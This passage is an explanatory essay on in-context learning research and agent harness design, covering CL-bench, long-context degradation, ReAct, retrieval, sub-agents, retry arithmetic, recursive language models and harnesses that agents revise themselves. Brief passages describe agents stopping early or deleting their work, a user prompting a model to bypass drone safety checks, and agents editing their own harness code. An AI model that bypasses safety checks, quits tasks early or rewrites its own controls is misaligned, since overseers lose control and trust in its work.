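T is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, C is how much more complex memorising is, and α and γ are fitted constants. C contains a third fitted constant. A longer list of tasks favours the general strategy because it makes memorising more complex and reduces its advantage in accuracy. Longer training favours memorising because evidence for the more accurate strategy accumulates. With a moderate number of tasks, a network may generalise for a while and then switch to memorising. With only three fitted constants, the model predicted the networks' outputs very closely in all three settings, although each setting had only two serious candidate strategies.

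*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found separate circuits for the two strategies in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. The memorising circuit condenses the whole sequence into a description of the chain, then uses that description to recall the chain's stored probabilities. The general circuit is an induction head that looks up what followed the current state earlier in the sequence.

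Gibson and colleagues place two thresholds on the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorises without ever reaching the best general strategy. Between the two, it generalises first and memorises later. Above the upper one, they expect it to keep generalising indefinitely, because it cannot store and retrieve the chains reliably. Wurgaft and colleagues instead saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with a great many tasks, though they agree the change could take so long that it never happens.

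Networks with wider layers were more prone to memorising in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. If that carries over to language models, a developer who enlarges a model without widening the variety of its training tasks could make it better at memorising without making it better at learning from its context. This gives some support to Amodei's view that reinforcement learning should cover a broad range of tasks.

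The variety probably also has to be of the right kind. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with weaker in-context learning. When they combined two small models adaptively, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice their parameters.

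### Prompts with thousands of examples

Context windows longer than GPT-3's made "many-shot" prompting possible, in which the prompt contains hundreds or thousands of examples. At 40 tokens each, 2,000 examples take up 80,000 tokens, about 39 times GPT-3's window. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reported that performance was still rising beyond 2,000 examples and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset.

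The gains are unlikely to come from recognition, which hardly improved with more examples in Pan and colleagues' experiments. They could come from learning a rule in finer detail, or from a better chance that the prompt contains an example similar to the new case. One experiment in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* points to the second explanation. In it, each example could attend only to nearby examples, while the final question could attend to all of them. The model did nearly as well as with full attention, so comparing distant examples with one another seems to have contributed little.

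Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, divided tasks along the same line, separating those where finding the most similar examples is enough from those where a model has to draw on all the examples together. The best of the 12 models they tested did well on the first kind with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many of the models got much worse on the second kind at only 16,000. These limits may differ for later models. In the shop, the first kind of task would be finding a past invoice like the present one, and the second would be inferring an unwritten discount policy from a thousand invoices.

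### An ability that training produces

In-context learning does not seem to depend on human language. Breslow and colleagues tested Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, on 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits. They wrote the bits as DNA letters for Evo2 and as digits for Qwen3, a family of language models. Both improved by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples grew by the same factor. With a single example, Evo2 did worse than a program that always guesses the most common answer, so its later success came from the examples. Large-scale training to predict richly patterned data therefore seems to be enough to produce in-context learning.

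The ability to learn from context has also grown with training and, in several experiments, with model size. Xie and colleagues found that larger networks learned better from context even when their pretraining loss was the same as that of smaller ones. Pan and colleagues found that the ability to learn new labels was largely confined to the bigger models. A developer who stops enlarging models still relies on an ability that large-scale training produced.

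Size alone does not determine the result, though. In the made-up-word test, Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, applied the definitions. Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-7B at different points in its pretraining by blocking its attention to parts of the prompt and measuring how the answer changed. At first, the ending of the closest example influenced the answer more than the word "many" in the question did. This reversed somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. The model began to pick the right form from four options more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, but could not write it without options until about 3.6 trillion.

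The 2022 scaling law implies about 140 billion training tokens for a model of 7 billion parameters. This model learned to combine definitions only after more than ten times that amount. A developer who looked only for the lowest loss per unit of training compute would have stopped training long before that. More training doesn't guarantee the ability. Of the 16 series of models that Yang and colleagues followed, four ended clearly above chance, one was a partial success, and 11 never performed clearly above chance.

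They then trained some smaller models further to see what would produce the ability. A 360-million-parameter model still could not write the missing form after training that penalised attention heads favouring copying. Extra text that defined terms and later used them did not help a 1.7-billion-parameter model either. Training on synthetic documents that defined endings and then required models to supply them did work. Exercises made from real documents taught models to follow new meanings for labels, but did not change their performance on the made-up words. Models improved at the uses of context they practised. If that holds for larger models, a language model may lack some ways of learning from context because its training never required them, and a better prompt would not supply them.

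## How much that is new can be learned in context

In Yang and colleagues' test, a model had to combine two definitions of made-up words. Someone starting a job has to learn far more, including the firm's products, rules and past mistakes. Premise 2 holds only if models can learn this much in context, and to test that, researchers need material the models can't have seen in training.

### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

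In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the technology company Tencent and Fudan University, released a test of this kind called CL-bench ("CL" stands for context learning). Specialists wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 accompanying tasks, and each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. Some contexts are entirely invented, such as the laws and past cases of a fictional country. Others alter real material, such as by changing a scientific definition, or draw on recent and obscure sources. The context contains everything the task requires, so the model does not have to search for anything.

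One context is the software manual of a fictional drone-delivery company. The model has to turn users' requests into commands, using only functions that appear in the manual. If a request is unsafe, it must refuse and offer a safe alternative. In one task, a user asks for drone D-998 to carry hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a function called force_launch_override(). Gemini 3 Pro detected that the manual has no such function and refused, but its alternative left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not enter the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the task's four criteria.

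That counts as a failure, because CL-bench treats a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. Tasks have an average of 16.6 criteria, covering facts, calculations, completeness and format. GPT-5.1 judges each one yes or no. People who checked 100 of its assessments found more than 90% of them accurate.

All-or-nothing grading lowers scores a great deal. If an answer met each criterion with the same probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of solving an average task would be

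p^16.6

This gives 43% when p is 0.95 and 17% when p is 0.90. Real criteria are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. The same effect appears in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which reports results on 615 questions under two scoring rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% under the standard rule and 49.6% under a rule that required complete answers.

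GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks on CL-bench, the most of the ten models. The average was 17.2%, which the formula would predict for models that meet about nine criteria in ten. Such a model could be quite useful to someone who checks its work, but it would be much less useful as an agent working alone, because a single missing safety command can ruin a delivery. How well people would do is unknown. Dou and colleagues set no human baseline, because the specialists who wrote the contexts already know the answers and other people may lack the background to follow them.

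| Kind of task | What the context might contain | Tasks GPT-5.1 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Applying specialist knowledge | The laws and past cases of an invented country | 25.3% |
| Applying a system of rules | A new game or programming language | 23.7% |
| Following a procedure | A product manual | 23.8% |
| Discovering a pattern | Measurements from an experiment | 18.1% |

In the first three rows, the model has to apply rules stated in the context. In the last row, it often has to infer the rule from data, and the ten models solved only about 12% of these tasks on average. But inferring rules is not always harder than applying them. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems, whose rules the context states.

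GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied something in 62% (many answers did both). Stronger models tended to ignore less but misapplied the context about as often as weaker ones. Extra reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks at low effort and 23.7% at high effort, and *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports experiments in which it did best at medium effort. The later GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%.

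*Context Scaling* (2026) lists four things that can go wrong with information an agent needs: it can be unavailable, distorted, badly selected, or unused when the model decides. CL-bench largely removes the first three by giving the model a complete and well-organised context. A harness therefore could not prevent most of the failures recorded on CL-bench just by finding better documents.

### Everyday records and newer models

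The same research groups followed in April 2026 with *CL-bench Life*, which has 405 tasks based on chats, notes, activity logs and other everyday records. In one, a book club plans a dinner over a long group chat. The date and venue keep changing, members have conflicting requirements, and the model must work out who came and whether the final plan suited them. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. In group chats, models often confused one person with another. Because the tasks involve familiar concepts, this benchmark mainly tests whether a model can piece together scattered facts, and is weaker evidence about learning unfamiliar concepts. Scores were also low on *CLBench-V*, which combines images and text. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

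OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so neither result measures the strongest models of late 2026. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, tracks the public leaderboard on its *CL-bench* page. Results from elsewhere are hard to compare with the original ones because scores depend heavily on the judge. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) tested five models on CL-bench with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and they solved between 1.7% and 6.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 3.7%. The paper attributes that score to format errors and suggests that GPT-5.4 may also be a stricter judge, so the low scores don't show that models have got worse.

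High scores from newer models would also need careful interpretation. Tencent claims "solid gains" in context learning for its Hy3 preview model of April 2026, but it helped build both benchmarks and says it based them on its own business scenarios. Anyone can download the CL-bench tasks, so a model trained after February 2026 may have seen some of them. Higher scores could then come partly from memory, which the invented material was meant to rule out.

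### Representing a structure and using it

A model may misapply information in its context because it registers the information but can't use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using a structure much simpler than a legal code.

They assigned unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", to the squares of a grid measuring 4 by 4 or 5 by 5. The model never sees the grid. It sees only a random walk, which lists the words in the order a traveller would meet them when moving from square to neighbouring square. After enough steps, the vectors inside the model begin to reflect the layout. One measure of this is

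sum of ‖h_i − h_j‖² over neighbouring words ÷ sum of ‖h_i − h_j‖² over all pairs

where h_i is the model's average vector for word i at a given layer. The ratio falls as the vectors of neighbouring words move closer together relative to the rest. Since the researchers assigned the words to squares at random, and did so many times over, the model can't have known the layout from training.

They then added a handful of examples of a rule, usually ten, and asked the model to apply it to a new word. Under one rule, each word leads to the word two squares below it, so "city" might lead to "wing". The four open models in this experiment had between 4 and 27 billion parameters. The models did best on the smaller grid, where they were still right only about 40% of the time. When the rule was a single step, a model could have scored about 30% by naming any word that had appeared next to the given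 one in the walk.

To test whether the models had failed because they could not infer the rule, the researchers gave them the coordinates of every word in plain text. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models got more than 75% right on the smaller grid. The models could often infer the rule from an explicit map, but not from the one they had formed themselves. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples of the rule than they had during the walk.

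In a second experiment, the models only had to give a possible next word in the walk. They did so reliably when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when they had to reply to a user message containing the walk. Their vectors reflected the grid about equally well in both cases. The models may not need a map to continue the walk directly, since an induction head could supply the word.

Lepori and colleagues also tested frontier reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models solved the task with the hidden grid only some of the time. Written reasoning may help because it turns a pattern held only in the vectors into text, which the model can use like the rest of its context. For example, a model that has read a thousand of the shop's invoices might encode which customers get similar discounts, but use that pattern to price a new order only if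 it writes the pattern down first.

### Why long contexts degrade

Many models also use their context less well as it gets longer. Part of the reason is distraction. Because an attention head's softmax shares add up to one, irrelevant tokens reduce the relevant one's share. Suppose one token is relevant and scores 8, and n others score 0. The relevant token's share is then

e^8 / (e^8 + n)

An attention head that gives the relevant token 75% of its attention among 1,000 other tokens would give it only 3% among 100,000 if the scores stayed the same. To keep the share at 75%, the head would have to raise the relevant token's score by about 4.6. Real heads can learn to distinguish tokens this sharply, but it is harder when the irrelevant text resembles the relevant text, as an old copy of the shop's tax module resembles the current one.

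Models can also have trouble relating tokens that are far apart. Many transformers encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, so the match between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. A model trained only on texts of 8,000 tokens has never had to relate tokens 100,000 apart and may score such pairs badly. Developers usually deal with this by adding a stage of training on longer texts.

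In his interview with Patel, Amodei attributed the degradation to training models on short contexts and then serving them with long ones. Training on long contexts is harder, and serving them takes a lot of memory, but he considers these engineering problems that don't require a research breakthrough.

Recent results from China are consistent with his view. According to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (November 2026), a news report on the SuperCLUE benchmark, Tencent's Hy4 scored 88.86 on very long contexts, 41 points more than its preview version. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 77.80, 33 points more than its predecessor. Both models' overall scores rose by only about 18 points. These gains suggest that the earlier weakness on long contexts was not a fixed limit, although the developers changed much else at the same time.

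Length does not explain most of the failures on CL-bench, however. Inputs there average 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000. The models did solve fewer tasks as inputs grew longer, but this may partly reflect the type of task, since the pattern-discovery tasks were the hardest and also had the longest inputs on average. In *CL-bench Life*, success was only weakly related to length. Distraction does not seem to be the main cause either. *Shapley Context Pruning* removed the passages it ranked as less useful, which should help a distracted model. Yet four of the five models then solved fewer tasks, and the fifth improved by only a quarter of a percentage point. These differences are small, so the result is weak evidence. Amodei may well be right about why performance falls with length, but that does not explain the low scores on shorter contexts.

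Training with longer contexts can also make models worse. In *Information Abundance Paradox* (also titled *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*), Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the length of the context window within each size. On tests of language understanding and stored knowledge, the models did best with a window of about 2,048 tokens and got worse with longer ones, even though longer windows used more compute. They predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192 tokens.

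The researchers think this happens because training does less to store a fact in a model's weights when the fact is usually in its context. They tested this more directly by further training Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were from the right subject. Models that had trained with more relevant documents did better when documents at test time supported the right answer. They did worse when there were no documents, and worse again when the documents supported a wrong answer.

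The test questions in the pretraining experiments came without any long context, so the results show a loss of stored knowledge but not how well the models would have used a long document. Frontier models are also far larger and learn from much more varied data. Still, the experiments suggest that Amodei's remedy of training a model on longer contexts to close the gap may also make the model more dependent on them. Such a model would probably follow the shop's invoicing manual more closely, even where it is out of date.

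### Does context only jog the model's memory?

Prompts might improve a model's performance without teaching it anything new, only by helping it recall what it learned in training. Xie and colleagues give a precise version of this sceptical view, in which examples only select a concept the model already knows. If this fully explained in-context learning, premise 2 would fail for anything that training had left out.

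When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts to test whether models could solve the tasks from memory, the success rate fell below 1%. This shows that complete answers depend on the context, but not how much of each answer comes from it, because all-or-nothing grading hides partial knowledge. By the formula above, a model that met 75% of the criteria from general knowledge and common sense would still solve only 0.8% of the tasks.

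Tests with arbitrary material give a clearer result. When researchers filled a grid with words at random, the layout appeared in a model's vectors, though training can't have taught the model that "city" was two squares above "wing". Training also can't have taught a language model which symbol Pan and colleagues would assign to favourable reviews. At least some of the information in a model's answers therefore comes from the context alone, so context does more than help a model recall what it learned in training.

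One could still object, more modestly, that a model may learn new facts in context but handle them only in ways it learned in training. Dou and colleagues themselves describe context learning as a process in which the context supplies the knowledge and the model supplies the reasoning. A lawyer does much the same when she reads a foreign statute, and most people would say that she has learned something. The objection therefore weakens premise 2 only if general intelligence requires ways of reasoning that a model hasn't learned in training and can't assemble from those it has. The hidden grid suggests that such gaps exist, at least in the models of early 2026. The open models could form a map and could follow a rule on a map, but they often failed to do one after the other.

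Interactive tests come closer to learning on the job, because the model has to find out for itself what it needs to know. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes it in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* as a common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. The best result on ARC Prize's standard harness rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, so findings that models can't cope with unfamiliar tasks may soon be out of date. A model can't remember the solution to a game it has never seen, but it may have practised on many similar games, and a high score doesn't show whether the same skill would work in a job that has little in common with them.

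Other tests follow improvement over time. For ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a research group at the owner of TikTok let models work on 134 real-world tasks for 12 hours and fitted average performance with the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time in hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that level, and β sets how quickly it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted S_max is 0.55, t_mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93, which gives a performance of about 0.30 after one hour and 0.51 after twelve. The curve fits the observed hours very closely, but S_max is an extrapolation. GLM 5.1 has the highest fitted S_max of the five models, at 0.63, although its curve reaches only about 0.38 after twelve hours.

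The weights stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from what the models did and saw during those hours. Some of it may not be learning, because an agent with more time can make more attempts and keep the best one without learning from the failures. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, researchers need a comparison in which the model gets the same number of attempts but keeps no record of the earlier ones.

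Epoch AI has run similar comparisons with a game it calls EBR. A model plays the game ten times, eight for learning and two for scoring, and Epoch has measured the gain against runs with parts of the set-up removed. Since September 2026 it has analysed those gains internally and no longer publishes them as interactive charts.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests the same ability on 301 tasks arranged in six sequences, where experience from one task can help with later ones. Its leaderboard lists gain separately from reward, since a model that already knew how to do the tasks could earn a high reward without learning anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning leads with an average reward of 0.196. Its average gain was 0.241, and its average cost was about $30. Inside Claude Code, a programming harness, the same model had the same average gain, but its average reward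 was 0.185 and its average cost was about $39.

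## How a harness turns a model into an agent

A model can learn from its context only what the context contains, and on its own it can add only the text it writes, so the harness has to supply everything else. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of agent systems, divides the harness's work among six components, which present observations, manage the context, run the control loop, carry out actions, store the state of the job and check the results. They are easiest to follow in the order a job needs them. Suppose the owner of the shop whose invoicing program sometimes charges tax twice asks an agent to fix it.

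### The loop of reasoning and acting

A bare model answers once and stops. If asked about the double tax, it can list likely causes but can't look at the code to find the right one. The harness overcomes this limit by calling the model repeatedly, each time with the result of the model's last action.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop the form that most agents still resemble. On each turn, the model writes a thought and an action. The harness carries out the action, adds the result (the observation) to the context and calls the model again. In the shop example, the thought might be that the program adds tax to each line of an invoice and then again to the total. The action would be to search the code for "tax", and the observation would be a list of matching files.

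Before ReAct, an agent of this kind chose from a set A of actions that affect the outside world. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. If c_t is the context at step t and the model writes a thought a_t, the next context is simply

c_(t+1) = (c_t, a_t)

The thought changes nothing outside the model, but later steps can use it like any other text.

"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested a loop of written thoughts and actions on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, using a few worked examples in the prompt and no changes to the weights. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of 134 games, while the best prompt without thoughts completed 45%. Without thoughts, the agent failed to divide goals into parts or lost track of what it had already done. On HotpotQA, a set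 of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, ReAct got 27.4% right, slightly less than the 29.4% that PaLM got by reasoning without tools. Combining the two methods raised the score to 35.1%.

The reason for ReAct's gains is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success in games like ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resemble the test tasks, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could reduce that success. Resemblance alone can't explain the gap between 71% with thoughts and 45% without them, because Yao and colleagues built both prompts from the same examples. But the criticism makes the 2022 results weaker evidence that the model was planning. It doesn't apply to the loop itself, since the agent without thoughts also received an observation after every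 action.

### Tool calls

A model's only output is text. To let it act, the harness gives the model a format for calling functions, usually the function's name and its inputs, and runs the function whenever the model writes a call in that format. Yao and colleagues provided three functions for HotpotQA. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, another returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and the third submitted the answer.

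Even these crude tools changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. In a sample the researchers read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when PaLM reasoned without tools, and for none of the failures with ReAct. Faulty reasoning, including cases in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, and searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23%.

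*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review that includes new experiments, reports that an agent can perform worse with a large collection of tools whose descriptions overlap than with a plain command line. It also recommends enforcing prohibitions in code. A harness can refuse to run a command that would delete an invoice, whereas an instruction never to delete one only adds text to the context.

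### Retrieval, memory and compaction

The weights contain nothing about this shop's code, so the harness searches the stored files, by exact words or by similarity of meaning, and copies the matching passages into the context. This is called retrieval. The agent might read 300 lines out of 40,000.

A model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent writes notes to a file, and the harness puts them back into the context when they are relevant. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish working memory, which covers the current job, from experience that may help with later jobs. For the tax bug, the working notes might record that the owner wants past invoices left alone, while the lasting notes might explain how to run the program's tests.

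Notes can also do harm. If an agent adds a rule after every failure, its notes fill up with contradictory rules, some meant to prevent mistakes that never happened. In the experiments Shah and Kathrotia reviewed, short prohibitions worked better than step-by-step advice, which made agents rigid when a task departed from the template. General documentation about the code added little when the agent's difficulty was writing the fix.

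The job's history grows with each step, and every call processes all of it again. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a job of 100 steps processes 10.1 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. Storing the computations for the repeated part reduces this work. Eventually the history no longer fits in the context window, and many models start to use it poorly long before then. With compaction, the harness replaces older parts of the history with a summary. Summarising the history into 2,000 tokens every 20 steps would cut the total to about 2.3 million tokens, not counting those used to make the summaries.

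Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) point out in *Recursive Language Models* that compaction assumes the agent can safely forget some early details. A summary might keep the location of the tax code but lose the instruction about past invoices. A gentler method hides only old tool outputs, such as long file listings, which the agent can fetch again if needed. In experiments cited by Shah and Kathrotia, hiding them reduced the tokens used per task, and agents solved at least as many tasks as before.

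### Sub-agents

Some parts of a job require a lot of reading for a short answer. To find every place where the program calculates tax, an agent may have to open 60 files. The harness can hand this to a sub-agent, which is another run of the same model or a cheaper one that starts with its own empty context. The sub-agent reads the files, and only its three-line answer enters the main agent's context. Several sub-agents can work at the same time.

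A sub-agent has only the information in its instructions. If the main agent leaves out that the shop sells in two countries, the sub-agent may mistake the second country's tax calculation for a duplicate. Delegation also saves space in the context but doesn't improve the model's reasoning, so it helps little with a problem that fits comfortably in one prompt. This may be why Habryka had seen so few cases in which dividing a task worked better than a well-written prompt.

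### Checking and retrying

A model on its own can't run the code it writes to see whether it works. With a harness, the agent can write a test that reproduces a bug, such as a double charge, confirm that the test fails, change the code and run the test again. If it still fails, the harness adds the error message to the context and the model tries again.

The value of this depends on how many steps the job has. Suppose all n steps must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p. The chance of completing the job is then p^n. At 95% per step, a job of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time. Now add a checker that catches a fraction c of the errors, and allow one retry for each error it catches. A step succeeds if the model is right the first time, or if it is wrong, the checker notices and the second attempt is right:

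q = p + (1 − p) · c · p

| Arrangement | One step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| Checker catches half the errors, one retry | 97.4% | 59% | 0.5% |
| Checker catches every error, one retry | 99.75% | 95% | 61% |
| Checker catches every error, two retries | 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% |

More retries help only if the checker is good. With a checker that catches half the errors, even unlimited retries would raise success over 20 steps by less than one percentage point, because an unnoticed error never leads to a retry. Premise 3, which requires agents to work for a long time, therefore depends heavily on whether the work can be checked. Code with a good set of tests comes close to the third row, while a market forecast or legal advice may be nearer the first.

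The 95% figure is illustrative, and the calculation treats steps and attempts as independent. A model often fails the second time for the same reason as the first. If a retry works only half the time, the success rate over 20 steps is 60% instead of 95%, even with a perfect checker. The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct step. If it rejects one correct step in ten and the harness keeps whatever the second attempt produces, the success rate falls from 95% to 86%. One mistake can also cause others, as when the agent misreads a file and the error stays in its notes.

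The assumptions also fail in ways that help the agent. Many steps are not essential, and an agent can repair an early mistake much later, for instance when a test fails and it traces the failure to the line it got wrong. An agent that makes mistakes on 5% of its steps can therefore have a success rate well above 36%.

AutoGPT already had most of these parts in 2023, yet it accomplished little of real use, as Herd conceded. The calculation suggests that unreliable checking was one reason. AutoGPT checked each subgoal with another call to the model, and a model that has misread a web page may well misread it again when it judges its own work. Such a checker misses many errors, and when it does catch one, a retry tends to repeat it. Users also seldom supply anything like a set of tests with a broad goal. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's, so we can't tell from AutoGPT how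 much of its failure was due to the harness.

### When to stop

A loop needs a stopping rule. ReAct stopped when the model called the function that submits an answer. The version that fell back on reasoning without tools also had a seven-step limit on HotpotQA, because Yao and colleagues found that more steps did not improve results.

Agents can also stop too soon. Shah and Kathrotia count early stopping among the most common failures in coding and command-line tasks, and report that blocking it brings one of the largest gains of any harness change. For the tax bug, the harness could keep the agent from finishing until the new test and all the old ones pass and the changes touch only the files involved. If an agent instead keeps going without making progress, the harness can count repeated commands and errors, and prompt the model to change its approach when the count gets too high. A limit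 on total steps or cost ends any run that the other rules fail to stop.

### Recursive language models

All these parts still leave the main model with one context window, into which anything it reads must fit. In the design of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, a long input never enters that window as a whole. The model treats it as data and examines it by writing programs, in five stages:

1. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to get at the rest.
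2. The model writes code to inspect the input, for example by searching it or cutting it into pieces.
3. The harness runs the code and returns a short excerpt of whatever the code prints. The full results stay in variables.
4. The code can itself call a language model on any piece of the input, inside a loop if necessary, and store the replies.
5. The cycle repeats until the code fills a variable named "Final", and the harness returns its contents as the answer.

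Suppose the shop's owner wants a list of every pair of customers whose complaints describe the same fault. A thousand complaints make 499,500 pairs. The model can write a loop that labels each complaint in 1,000 short calls to a smaller model, and code can then compare the labels. No single call has to include all the complaints. In an ordinary harness, the main model has to write each request to a sub-agent itself, which is practical for ten requests but not for a thousand.

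The researchers tested the design with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the code. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions whose answers are spread across several documents in a set of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and add up the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, the researchers' own variant, it has to compare nearly every pair of entries.

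| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding harness, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive design, no model calls inside the code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
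| Recursive design, one level of model calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus only because the input did not fit in its 272,000-token context window. OpenCode, a stronger baseline, did slightly better than the recursive design on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Most of the gain on those two tests therefore came from moving the input out of the context, which an ordinary coding harness such as OpenCode can also do. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction because, to save money, the researchers used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries.

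On the other two tests, the model calls inside the code mattered. Without them, the model had to classify entries by keywords, and on OOLONG it did worse than GPT-5 alone. OOLONG has only 50 tasks, so the improvement from 44 to 56 amounts to six tasks. The OOLONG-Pairs result comes from 20 queries, but the difference is very large. With three levels of calls, the score rose to 76. An average OOLONG-Pairs query cost $0.33 with one level of calls and $0.16 with GPT-5 alone.

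The design also depends heavily on the model's ability to write code and divide problems. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on OOLONG with one level of calls and 26 with two, because it often wrote faulty code and the faults multiplied at each level. On a test of long chains of reasoning, the recursive design raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% on the chess problems but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on the mathematics problems. The model did not always divide problems well without help. When the researchers added hints on how to do so, its mathematics score rose to 32.0%.

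A follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), keeps the input in a variable but no longer requires programs to call the model. It focuses on choosing the best of several candidate programs.

### Harnesses that revise themselves

A harness consists mostly of text and code, and language models can write both, so a model can revise the harness it runs in. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an early example, a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of variants to build on. The rules for choosing among the variants stay fixed.

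A more recent system is easier to follow, because its developers started from almost nothing and published the changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, a different group from the one that developed recursive language models, began with a short prompt, tools for files and commands, and a few one-sentence instructions. There were no sub-agents, and the control against endless loops was switched off. The model's weights and the tests stayed the same throughout. Each round of revision had three stages:

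1. The agent attempts a set of "held-in" tasks. The evaluation system groups the failures by what the test rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general weakness lay behind it.
2. The same model receives these groups, together with records of successes to preserve and of edits already attempted. It proposes several small changes to the harness, each aimed at one weakness.
3. The evaluation system runs each changed harness on the held-in tasks and on "held-out" tasks whose records the model never sees. If Δ_in and Δ_out are the changes in the number of tasks passed, it accepts an edit only when neither is negative and at least one is positive. It merges the accepted edits, and the next round begins.

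The researchers applied this to three models on three benchmarks: command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and jobs that involve several apps (AppWorld). The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed with the first and final harnesses, over both sets of tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
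| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

The edits behind these gains are simple. MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create the required output file early and improve it later, and a message that appears after 50 tool calls and tells the agent to stop repeating itself. Qwen3.5 added instructions to check for missing software before starting, never to repeat a failed command unchanged, and to take no more than three exploratory steps in a row without changing something. GLM-5 made sure that settings changed in one command still applied in the next.

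For example, on one task under the first harness, Qwen3.5 wrote the required program, ran into errors while editing it, deleted the file and stopped, which left nothing to test. Under the revised harness, a tool error triggered a reminder to produce the missing file. The model wrote the program again, corrected it, checked its output and left the file in place.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the held-out results help decide which edits are kept, and an edit can be accepted through luck. The samples are also small. MiniMax M2.5's rise from 40.5% to 61.9% on the held-out part of Terminal-Bench amounts to nine more successes in 42 attempts. The baseline is also a deliberately bare harness, and an experienced engineer would have included many of these rules from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do some of that engineer's work, but not that the model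 does it better.

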